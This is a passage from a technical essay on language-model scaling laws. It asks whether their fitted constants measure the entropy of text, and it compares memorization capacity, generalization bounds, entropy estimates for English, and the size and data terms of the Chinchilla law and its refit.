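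The same comparison can be made per parameter for other networks. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical language-model loss of around 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. This is the part of each token the model fails to predict and would have to memorize to fit the text exactly. The paper also puts the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

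| Network and data | Data per parameter | Bits to memorize per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 network, random labels | 0.03 labels | 0.1 |
| Compute-optimal language model | 20 tokens | 58 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 tokens | 5,400 |

If each parameter can store 3.6 bits, the image network has more than enough capacity to memorize its training data. The compute-optimal model would need 16 times as many parameters to memorize its training text, and the 8-billion-parameter model would need 1,500 times as many, or roughly 12 trillion.

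The capacity figure is uncertain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on another family of transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on synthetic biographies, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the literature as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Applying any of these figures to a model with billions of parameters is an extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues used random strings only on models with up to about 20 million.

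The conclusion holds even if the 8-billion-parameter model could use all 32 bits of every weight to store text, because its capacity would still be about 170 times too small to hold its training data. Large models do memorize some passages, especially ones that recur in the data, but these can only be a small part of that data.

The weights, together with the text compressed using the model's predictions, form a complete description of the text, and no lossless description can be shorter than the entropy on average. Memorization can therefore push the training loss below the entropy by no more than the size of the weights. For this model, that is at most 256 billion bits, or about 0.012 nats per token over 15 trillion tokens, whereas the image network could go 2.3 nats below the entropy. This limit is much looser for a compute-optimal model, where memorization could account for about 0.12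 nats per token even at 3.6 bits per parameter.

### A bound on overfitting

The entropy argument limits how far the training loss can fall below the floor, but it doesn't show that the model will do as well on new text. Finzi and colleagues address that by splitting the test loss into three parts:

$$\text{test loss}=\underbrace{R^*}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{(\text{training loss}-R^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{(\text{test loss}-\text{training loss})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

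Their approximation gap includes the error that results when training doesn't find the best weights, so it differs from the approximation error of the hypothesis class. They bound only the generalization gap.

The idea behind the bound is that a model with a short description can't have tailored itself to much noise. They shorten the description by quantization, which rounds each weight to a few bits, and check how much the training loss goes up. They also mix a little uniform probability into the predictions, so that no single token can cost an unlimited amount. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so they use an inequality that compares the loss on each token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same context. With high probability, the gap between the test loss of the modified model and the training loss of the original is at most

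$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+\text{quantization gap},\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2.$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, b the number of bits per weight after rounding, and V the vocabulary size. C is the length of the model's description in nats per training token, and Σ measures how much the loss varies. The first numerical column below is the paper's own example, with b = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000. The second column changes only the number of tokens per parameter.

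| Term, in nats per token | 20 tokens per parameter | 1,875 tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C ln V | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Σ√C | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| √(2C) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Quantization gap | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.16 |

Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats per token, so a bound of 1.8 on the gap above a training loss of 2 is meaningful, but it is nearly as large as the training loss. The bounds in the second column are much tighter, provided that a model trained on so much more data can be rounded equally well. Observed gaps are even smaller, and Finzi and colleagues describe them as extremely small compared with the other two parts of the loss, at least when a model sees its data only once or a few times.

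The bound fell as model size grew in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Adding up how far the loss during training exceeded the final loss gives an estimate of how much information a model absorbs from its data. This estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so information per parameter should shrink with scale. For the Pythia models, though, counting rounded weights gave a tighter bound than using this estimate.

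The bound covers only new tokens that follow contexts in the training data, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish generalization to full sequences. It also leaves R\* unknown. Ruling out severe overfitting implies that the excess loss is mostly in the approximation gap, but we still don't know how big that gap is.

### Gwern's conjecture about brains

In the speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes that the shortage of parameters matters a great deal. He conjectures that language models minimize variance, the error from predictions changing between retrainings on fresh data, while human brains minimize bias, the error that remains after averaging over many such retrainings. He suggests that brains do this by being extremely overparameterized and learning at a very high rate from small, diverse data sets. On this view, a brain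 performs poorly for a long time and memorizes little, but eventually reaches a solution that generalizes much better.

The sizes involved make this conjecture worth considering. Gwern cites an "extremely loosely estimated" 100 trillion parameters for the brain. Someone who took in a billion words while growing up, which is a generous figure, would have 100,000 parameters per word. He argues that the conjecture would also explain why people learn from so much less data than language models, why they forget so much, and why small adversarial changes to an input fool networks far more easily than people.

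Each of these puzzles has other possible explanations, and nobody knows how many network parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Gwern labels his confidence "unlikely". He proposes testing the idea by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, using learning rates that repeatedly rise to high values. The models would then be tried on adversarial and hard examples in tasks such as arithmetic and small-image classification. At 3.6 bits per parameter, memorizing a trillion tokens of text takes about 0.8 trillion parameters, so models with several trillion parameters could be overparameterized if their training data were limited to about a trillion tokens.

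If the conjecture were right, it would count against the claim that today's language models are nearly realizable, since they would have a large bias that more parameters could remove. It would be more favorable to the claim that a much larger network could be nearly realizable. That claim would still have to be tested by the network's performance on new inputs, because a network with enough spare parameters to represent a complicated rule can also use them to memorize noise, as the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did.

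Current language models have too few parameters to store their training text, so overparameterization can't support the case that they are nearly realizable. Having too few parameters does support the premise about measured loss, because it means the models can't get a low loss mainly by memorizing the text. To show that they are nearly realizable, we also need to know how far the loss is above the entropy of the text.

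## Does the constant in a scaling law measure the entropy of the data?

A model's measured loss is the sum of the data's entropy and the model's KL divergence from the true distribution, so a single measurement can't separate the two. Measuring models of many sizes might, because the entropy stays the same while the divergence should shrink as models grow. If the divergence shrinks regularly enough, researchers can extrapolate the loss to a model of unlimited size and take that value as the entropy.

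Henighan and colleagues did this for transformers trained on images, video and mathematics problems, using the law

$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

N is the number of weights and L_∞ is the constant. The other two numbers set how large a model must be before the second term gets small, and how quickly that term shrinks afterward.

### Finding the constant

No model reaches the constant, so researchers have to infer it from the shape of the loss curve. For 8×8 photographs, the fitted curve is 3.12 + (N/80)^−0.24 nats per token. The table shows the loss on this curve at four model sizes, and what remains after subtracting either 3.12 or a slightly lower constant.

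| Weights | Loss on the fitted curve | Loss minus 3.12 | Loss minus 3.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 3.224 | 0.104 | 0.124 |
| 10 million | 3.180 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 100 million | 3.154 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 1 billion | 3.140 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

With a constant of 3.12, every tenfold increase in size removes 42% of the remainder, as expected of a power law. With 3.10, the three increases remove 36%, 32% and 27%, so the remainder doesn't follow a power law. A fitting program adjusts all three parameters at once to minimize the error, but it also relies on whether the remainder shrinks by a constant fraction.

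This works well here because the constant is only 0.02 nats below the loss of the largest models. When a curve is still falling steeply, very different constants can fit almost equally well.

### Realizability as a premise

Henighan and colleagues can interpret the constant as entropy only because they assume that transformers are realizable learners in the limit of infinite size, so the fit can't also be evidence for that assumption.

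If the assumption is false, some divergence remains at any size, and the constant is the entropy plus that remainder. Suppose the true entropy of the 8×8 photographs were 590 nats per image, and transformers of every size missed patterns that would lower the loss by another 9 nats. The loss curves would look the same, so the fitted constant would still be 599 nats per image. The billion-weight model would still appear to be 3.8 nats above the entropy, when it was about 13 nats above it.

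Universal approximation theorems give the assumption some support, but they concern the best possible weights, while scaling laws describe the weights that training produces.

Even if the assumption is true, the constant can be larger than the entropy. If networks only begin to learn a pattern at a trillion weights, the pattern adds the same amount to the loss of every smaller network, and a fit to those smaller networks will include that amount in the constant. For instance, the constant would include the loss from guessing the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit product of two primes, although the product determines the factor.

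### Larger images and less certain gaps

The 8×8 result is the most favorable of the image results. The same calculation at higher resolutions, using the fits by Henighan and colleagues and a model with a billion weights, gives much larger gaps:

| Image size | Tokens per image | Constant, nats per image | Gap above the constant, nats per image | Growth in weights that halves the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
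| 8×8 | 192 | 599 | 3.8 | 18 times |
| 16×16 | 768 | 2,028 | 28 | 23 times |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 6,758 | 356 | 207 times |

A model would need about 10^24 weights to bring the gap for 32×32 images down to 3.8 nats. Henighan and colleagues make a similar forecast for computation, measured in petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). Reaching a gap of one nat per image would take about 1,900 petaflop-days at 8×8, 17 billion at 16×16 and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32×32. Ordinary photographs are much larger than 32×32, so the law gives no reason to expect near-perfect models of them.

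The gap is also much less certain than the constant. For 8×8 images, extrapolating to unlimited data gave 599 nats per image and extrapolating to unlimited compute gave 602. Henighan and colleagues present this agreement as a consistency check, and half a percent is excellent precision for an estimate of entropy. But the 3-nat difference is nearly as large as the 3.8-nat gap being measured. For video, the fits against model size and against compute gave constants of 1.01 and 0.95 nats per token, a difference of 0.06, while the gap at a billion weights is about 0.09.

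One problem is that the law for model size describes fully trained models, and the largest ones hadn't finished training. If their losses were still a little too high, the constant is too high as well. Henighan and colleagues therefore trust the fits against compute more.

They also found that their laws can't all hold indefinitely. A model that sees its data once shouldn't do better than a model trained as well as possible on the same data. Yet their curve for loss against compute, when extended, eventually drops below their curve for loss against data, so at least one of the fitted trends must fail by that point. This is a fairly serious warning, because reading the constant as entropy depends on extending a trend indefinitely.

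The losses on individual images support their reading. They measured the loss on each of a thousand random 32×32 test images and found a constant plus a power law in nearly every case, with similar curves for easy and hard images. If the average had blended very different curves, a simple extrapolation would be harder to defend.

### Classification after the loss flattens

The small gap between a model's loss and the fitted constant can still contain a lot of useful information. Henighan and colleagues took their 32×32 image models, replaced the output layer with a classifier, and trained them further to sort ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. The image-modeling loss was flattening out above roughly ten million weights, and on the fitted curve it falls by only about 2% between ten million and a hundred million. But the classification loss and error rate kept falling along a power law, with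 no sign of a floor. Models trained from scratch on classification showed no such trend, and the larger ones overfitted.

This is less surprising because naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whereas the total loss on a 32×32 image is around 7,000 nats. A model could capture nothing about the object's class and still have a loss within 0.1% of the entropy. Henighan and colleagues suggest that important semantic information lies in the "last few bits" above the entropy, although they also consider that pretraining may simply prevent overfitting.

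### Language models and the missing bend

For language, the fit had no constant. Using data from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and smaller versions of it, Henighan and colleagues report a loss of (N/1.47×10^14)^−0.070 nats per token. This formula goes to zero as models grow, which would imply that text is perfectly predictable. They don't draw that conclusion, and they offer no entropy estimate for language.

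The difficulty is that a slow power law with no constant is hard to tell from a faster one with a large constant. The second law below, 1 + 1.70 × (N/10^8)^−0.125, was chosen to match theirs at two sizes:

| Weights | No constant | Constant of 1 nat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 1 billion | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 10 billion | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 100 trillion | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 |

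Over a hundredfold range of sizes, the two laws differ by at most about 1%. Researchers would need very precise measurements or much larger models to choose between them.

The best-known constant for language comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models in 2022. Their law, named after their 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, adds a constant of 1.69 nats per token to one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the training data grows. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed the data from a published figure, refitted the law and got a constant of about 1.82, with a standard error of about 0.03.

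A difference of 0.13 nats is small relative to the total loss but large relative to the gap between a model's loss and the constant. The original fit puts the Chinchilla model about 0.25 nats per token above the constant, so raising the constant by 0.13 while keeping the model's loss the same would cut that gap roughly in half. Both figures depend on the formula, which assumes that the exponents stay fixed at all scales.

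### Constants where the entropy should be zero

Mathematics problems offer a cleaner test, because the answer follows from the question. Henighan and colleagues scored their models only on the answers, and they acknowledge that the entropy "should truly vanish" in this case. Their fits still have constants of 0.28 nats per token against model size and 0.14 against compute.

Two things limit what this result shows. The test problems were harder than the training problems, and the researchers expected some loss to remain on them even if the training loss went to zero. They also warn that weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small during training, may have distorted the fit against compute. Still, the answers have no entropy, so the constant of 0.28 can't be a measure of it. The constant must include errors, whether from the change in difficulty or from patterns that the models had barely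 begun to learn.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a language model's internal activations from a large dictionary of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to them in 2024. The constant in these laws can't be interpreted as entropy, because the score is squared error rather than log loss. In principle the error could even go to zero, since a large enough dictionary could include a unit for every activation pattern. The fits still needed a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. A likely explanation is that part of the activations is close to unstructured noise, which a growing dictionary captures so slowly that the error from it looks constant over the sizes anyone can test.

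### Two laws for the same code models

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted two formulas to the same losses, which lets us see how much the constant can depend on the formula. They trained 117 models on public code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights and 2 to 128 billion training tokens, and measured the loss on a private codebase. The first formula was Chinchilla, and the second was Farseer, in which the exponents change with model size. The researchers then trained three more models with a larger compute budget to see which formula predicted better.

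| | Chinchilla formula | Farseer formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of the loss, nats per token | 0.2193 | 0.0000008 |
| Average error on the 117 fitted models | 1.03% | 0.82% |
| Error on the three new models | 1.7% to 3.5% | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Share of the best new model's loss above the limit | 14% | nearly 100% |

The best of the new models had a loss of 0.254 nats per token. The two formulas fit the original models about equally well, but one implies that almost none of this loss can be eliminated and the other implies that almost all of it can.

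The Chinchilla formula overestimated the loss of all three new models, which suggests that its curve flattens too early. This is decent evidence that its constant, 0.2193, is too high, but weak evidence that the limit is near zero. With a trillion weights and unlimited data, the fitted Farseer formula gives about 0.014 nats per token. A model with that loss would typically give the next token in an unfamiliar codebase a probability of about 98.6%. It's hard to believe that the names programmers choose, the comments they write and their decisions about what to build next are that predictable.

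Luo and colleagues argue that the limit is near zero because contexts are long. In any real training set, a sequence of 4,095 tokens almost never appears twice, so nearly every such sequence has only one continuation in the data. Given that sequence, the next token has zero entropy.

This confuses the entropy of a finite data set with the entropy of the process that produced it. A record of 4,095 coin flips will also almost never appear twice, so it will have only one continuation in the data, but the next flip is still 50–50. A model could exploit the uniqueness of long contexts only by memorizing the training set, which wouldn't help on the private codebase Luo and colleagues used for testing.

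### An experiment with a known floor

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, avoided extrapolation by creating data whose entropy they could calculate. They used normalizing flows, networks that turn random noise into an image by reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, a flow gives an exact probability density for any image. They trained a separate flow on each class of photographs (cats, dogs and wild animals in one data set, ImageNet classes in another), then froze the flows and used them to generate labelled images.

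Within this artificial world, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of each class y for an image x:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,\pi_y}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,\pi_{y'}},$$

where π_y is the share of images in class y. The average entropy of these probabilities is the floor for any classifier. It came to 0.012 nats per image for the animals and 0.10 for ImageNet pictures at 64×64 pixels. For any trained classifier, the researchers could also compute the KL divergence directly.

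For the animal images, they compared ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, both trained from scratch. The total loss in the last column is the transformer's divergence plus the floor.

| Training images | ResNet-18, KL divergence | Vision transformer, KL divergence | Vision transformer, total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
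| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 | 0.129 |

The true floor is less than a tenth of the value, about 0.13 nats, that someone might reasonably infer from the transformer's total loss alone in the last two rows. The ResNet shows that a much lower loss was possible with the same data. A vision transformer may still be able to represent the true probabilities. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the stall to the lack of pretraining, which would make it a failure of learning from limited data. But the flat curve alone isn't enough to tell whether the stall comes from limited data or from a limit on what the transformer can represent.

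Khorasani and colleagues emphasize that the divergence keeps falling as a power law after the total loss seems to have levelled off. They attribute this to the floor, which they say dominates the total when there is a lot of data. Their figures for the animal images don't fit that explanation, because even the ResNet's divergence at 40,000 images is more than twice the floor. A simpler reason is that most of the power laws were so slow that the curves would look flat whatever the height of the floor. In their main animal experiment, four of the five networks had exponents between 0.030 and 0.039, so ten times as much data removed only 7% to 9% of the divergence.

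The experiment varied the amount of data rather than the size of the model, and it used at most 45,000 images. Its floor is for generated images, which are smoother than real photographs, so it doesn't measure the entropy of real images. It does directly test whether a plateau can be read as a floor, and the vision transformer's plateau differs from the floor by a factor of ten.

### What the predictor can see

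The floor for text depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor is given. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated this for English, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each symbol is reduces this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous symbol as well reduces it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.1.

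Henighan and colleagues note that in language and video, the loss on a token falls with its position in the context, again as a power law plus a constant. Images don't follow this pattern, because their hardest pixels are at the start and near the center. A language model with a window of 1,000 tokens predicts the tenth token from nine others and the last from 999, so its loss averages over hard and easy positions. The constant in its scaling law is at best the entropy averaged over the same positions. Lengthening the window lowers the constant, and a model whose loss was close to the old constant may be far from the new one.

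Information from outside the sequence has the same effect. When Henighan and colleagues gave billion-weight models a caption along with a 32×32 image, the caption supplied about 8 nats of information about the image. The image carries several thousand nats, but 8 nats is about twice the gap that led them to call their 8×8 models nearly perfect. For text, the author's name, the date or a search engine could lower the floor.

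### Estimates for English

Shannon also estimated the entropy of English using a person as the predictor. He showed his subject up to 100 characters of a passage and asked for guesses at the next one until the subject got it right. From the number of guesses needed at each position, he calculated an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character and a lower bound of 0.6. The upper bound holds even if the subject guesses imperfectly, but the lower bound requires the subject to guess characters in order from most to least likely, which people don't always do.

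Newer estimates use a large language model instead of a person. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) averages such a model's loss over a body of text and gets 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, consistent with Shannon's estimate. As the paper notes, the figure is an upper bound on the entropy.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates entropy without a language model. It counts which characters follow each recurring string in long prose from Project Gutenberg and groups strings with similar continuations. With Shannon's 27 symbols, the result is 0.77 bits per character. Counting tends to underestimate entropy when a string occurs only a few times, because the few continuations observed look more predictable than the full range. The method reduces this problem by ignoring rare strings.

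Recent web text may have a lower floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a range of 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte for text from August 2026, and calls uncertainty about the floor its most important limitation.

| Estimate | Method | Bits per character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon, 1951 | A person guessing characters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Chinchilla constant, 1.69 nats per token | Extrapolation from a scaling law | 0.6 to 0.8 |
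| Refitted constant, 1.82 nats per token | Extrapolation from a scaling law | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | Average loss of a language model | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Counts of recurring strings | 0.77 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Assumed floor for recent web text | 0.38 to 0.48 (per byte) |

The rows for the two constants assume three to four characters per token. The estimates also cover different kinds of text. Shannon's alphabet leaves out capitals and punctuation, the Gutenberg books are older prose, and web text contains predictable stock phrases. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects real variation in what people write.

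Shannon's estimate agrees with the Chinchilla constant, but his range is too wide for this to be much evidence that the constant is the entropy of English. At four characters per token, an uncertainty of 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, which is more than the 0.25 nats between the Chinchilla model's loss and the constant in the original fit. Shannon's range spans 0.7 bits per character. To show that a language model of that kind is close to the entropy floor, an estimate would have to be accurate to a few hundredths of a bit per character, and none of the estimates in the table is nearly that accurate.

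## Is the remaining loss due to model size or to data?

A language model's loss can stay above the entropy of its text because the network is too small or because it was trained on too little text. The part due to size matters more for realizability, because more text can't enlarge the network's hypothesis class. No estimate of the entropy of English is accurate enough to measure the whole gap between loss and entropy. However, scaling laws split the loss above their fitted constant into a term for model size and a term for data, and the size term is fairly stable across fits.

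### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this law to their language models:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and L the loss in nats per token. The constant, 1.69, is an estimate of the entropy of text, and it is open to the same doubts as other such estimates. The middle term depends only on model size and estimates the model-limited loss, the part of the reducible loss that remains at a given size however much data one adds. The last term depends only on the amount of training text.

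Hoffmann and colleagues motivate this form with a version of the split into approximation, estimation and optimization error. The size term represents approximation error, and the data term combines the other two, because a large model usually sees its text about once, so less text also means fewer training steps. Theory for two-layer networks suggests an exponent of 1/2 for size, and theory for gradient methods allows at most 1/2 for data. The fitted exponents are lower, so real models improve more slowly with size and data than these theories would allow.

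### Splitting a fixed budget

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. Suppose a developer makes the network 1% larger and pays for it with 1% less text. The size term falls by 0.34% of its value and the data term rises by 0.28% of its value. The trade is worth making until the two changes cancel:

$$0.34\times\text{size term}=0.28\times\text{data term}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\text{size term}}{\text{data term}}=\frac{0.28}{0.34}\approx 0.82$$

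A model at this point is compute-optimal. The ratio of the size term to the data term is the same for any amount of compute, so the size term always makes up 45% of the loss above the constant. Both terms shrink as compute grows, but neither reaches zero with finite compute. Halving both takes about 90 times as much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice. For 10^21 operations of training compute, the best model size was about 4.7 billion weights under an earlier law from OpenAI and about 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained one model near each size, and the smaller one did better. They then used as much compute as had gone into Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-weight model, to train a model with a quarter of the weights on over four times the text. That model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. A later reassessment, *Evaluating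 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also found the guidance robust.

### An overtrained model

Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. For the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the size term is 406.4/(8×10^9)^0.34, or about 0.17 nats per token, and the data term is 410.7/(15×10^12)^0.28, or about 0.08. Doubling the text would lower the loss by about 0.015 nats. Doubling the weights would use the same amount of compute and lower the loss by about 0.037 nats.

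These figures depend on the coefficients. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the same law to 240 reconstructed data points and gets a constant of 1.8172, a size term of 482.01/N^0.3478 and a data term of 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The table applies both versions to three models. All terms are in nats per token.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Size term, original | Data term, original | Size term, refit | Data term, refit |
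| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Overtrained example | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.173 | 0.032 |

The size term is nearly the same in both fits, but the data term in the refit is about half as large for Gopher and Chinchilla, and less than half as large for the overtrained model. Size accounts for 85% of the overtrained model's loss above the constant in the refit, compared with 67% in the original.

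There are good reasons to prefer the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed. The same error explains the original paper's narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

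The original coefficients also imply that about 70 training tokens per weight is optimal, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per weight. The refitted coefficients give an optimum of about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in the original paper.

We can also use the refit to calculate how much lower the loss would be without overtraining. The compute that trains 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens could instead train about 81 billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would have a model-size term of 0.077 and a data term of 0.074, so its loss would be about 0.05 nats per token lower. But it would be ten times as large and need much more compute to run.

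All of these numbers are extrapolations. The models used to fit the law had between 70 million and about 16 billion weights and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens is thirty times that maximum, and today's developers use different data and training methods. The ratio between the terms is probably more trustworthy than their exact values.

### Open-weight models and mixtures of experts

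Large open-weight models now often use a mixture-of-experts design, which keeps many of the weights in separate sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, the total number of weights and the number active per token. DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024) has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, and its developer reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (2025) is a dense model, which uses all of its weights on every token, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 family.

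The refitted law gives these terms, in nats per token:

| Model and count | Tokens per weight | Size term | Data term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 | 0.173 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all weights | 22 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active weights | 400 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| Kimi K2, all weights | 16 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Kimi K2, active weights | 480 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

Qwen3-8B is heavily overtrained. The two mixture models are close to compute-optimal if N counts all the weights, and clearly limited by size if it counts only the active ones. The scaling law can't be used to determine which count is right, because it was fitted to dense models, where the two are the same. Both counts restrict the hypothesis class, since the total weights limit how much the model can store and the active weights limit how much arithmetic it can do on a token. The effective N is probably somewhere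 between them. With either count, the data term is no larger than the size term in any of these models.

### The price of a smaller size term

Halving a term that falls as N^−α takes 2^(1/α) times as many weights, so a small difference in α greatly changes the number of weights needed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted power laws to several families of public models, scoring them all on the same recent web text. The exponents ranged from 0.191 for Pythia to 0.313 for Delphi, a newer open family of models with up to 25 billion weights.

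| Exponent | Growth in weights that halves the term | Starting from 8 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.348 (refit) | 7.3 times | 59 billion |
| 0.340 (original) | 7.7 times | 61 billion |
| 0.313 (Delphi) | 9.2 times | 73 billion |
| 0.191 (Pythia) | 38 times | 300 billion |

The Pythia figure probably overstates the difficulty. The Pythia models all trained on the same data, so any loss from having too little text stays roughly constant across sizes and makes the curve look flatter when loss is fit against size alone. The exponents also depend on the loss floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed, and a lower floor would make them smaller.

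Henighan and colleagues suggested calling their image models nearly perfect at about 0.02 nats per token. Reducing the size term for text to that level would take 4 to 5 trillion weights with the Chinchilla exponents, and more than 600 trillion with the Pythia exponent. A model with 4 to 5 trillion weights may be feasible, but at 20 tokens per weight, a compute-optimal model of that size would need about 90 trillion tokens, and its data term would still be about as large as its size term.

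### Why the size term is not pure approximation error

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the size term as depending entirely on what the network can represent, but their fit can't establish that. It only separates loss that varies with the number of parameters, N, from loss that varies with the amount of training data, D. Training may fail to find the best available weights, and the resulting extra loss may shrink in larger networks but stay the same with more text. The fit would then include this extra loss in the size term along with the approximation error.

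Training choices affect the loss of a fixed architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 417 million and 1.4 billion weights with each of two optimizers, Adam and AdamW, and the AdamW models ended with lower losses. Models of the same size had the same hypothesis class, so the difference came entirely from training. Because these runs used a limited amount of text, we can't tell which term of the scaling law the difference belongs to.

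Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, give a definition that suits the size term better. They split the expected loss into four parts:

- the Bayes error, which is the entropy;
- the misspecification error, which remains with unlimited data;
- the estimation error, from not yet knowing what unlimited data would have taught;
- the inferential error, from using the network's own output where an ideal reasoner would draw a better prediction from the same weights.

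They measure misspecification against the function that training converges to from its initial weights with unlimited data, which need not be the best function in the class. If gradient descent (which adjusts the weights step by step) always reaches a poor solution, the resulting error counts as misspecification even when the class contains the true function. Their split assumes that training converges, and that the result depends on the initial weights but not on which examples it sees.

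Some evidence suggests that different training runs settle on different solutions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models of the same size that differed only in their random seed. Averaging the models' log-probabilities gave a lower loss than the individual models had, and the improvement is exactly the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to each model. If every run had reached the same best-in-class predictor, the improvement would be zero. In their own character-level models, the improvement changed little once there were more than 25 bytes of text per weight. It did shrink with model size, with exponents of 0.118 to 0.200 across the public model families. So part of the loss comes from differences between runs, and that part depends on model size but barely responds to more text.

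Much of this variation seems to be determined early in training. Two runs that share the first half of their training show about 63% less variation than two fully independent runs.

This doesn't prove that the runs fell short of the best weights. Two networks could tie for best in the class and make different mistakes, and their average may be a function that no single network of that size can compute. The rest of the size-dependent loss also shrinks faster than the disagreement does, and in most comparisons a single larger model still beat an average of two or three smaller ones with the same total number of weights. That suggests that extra capacity does more than reduce the variation between runs, although averaging two or three models gives only part of the improvement that a large ensemble would.

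A more speculative argument is that the remaining loss comes from wasted capacity. In *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, Cho (2020) imagines a model that learns a coin's bias by storing the number of flips and heads. Each extra digit of memory lets it count ten times as many flips, so an efficient learner would not show the diminishing returns that scaling laws describe. Cho gets diminishing returns only by assuming that the count grows polynomially with model size, and he expected to find mistakes in his derivation. He suspects that networks are "far from optimal" at compressing data, because of either their architecture or their training. The analogy seems weak to me because text contains a huge number of separate patterns that each take up some capacity, so even an efficient network might improve slowly as it grows.

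### When the truth is in the class

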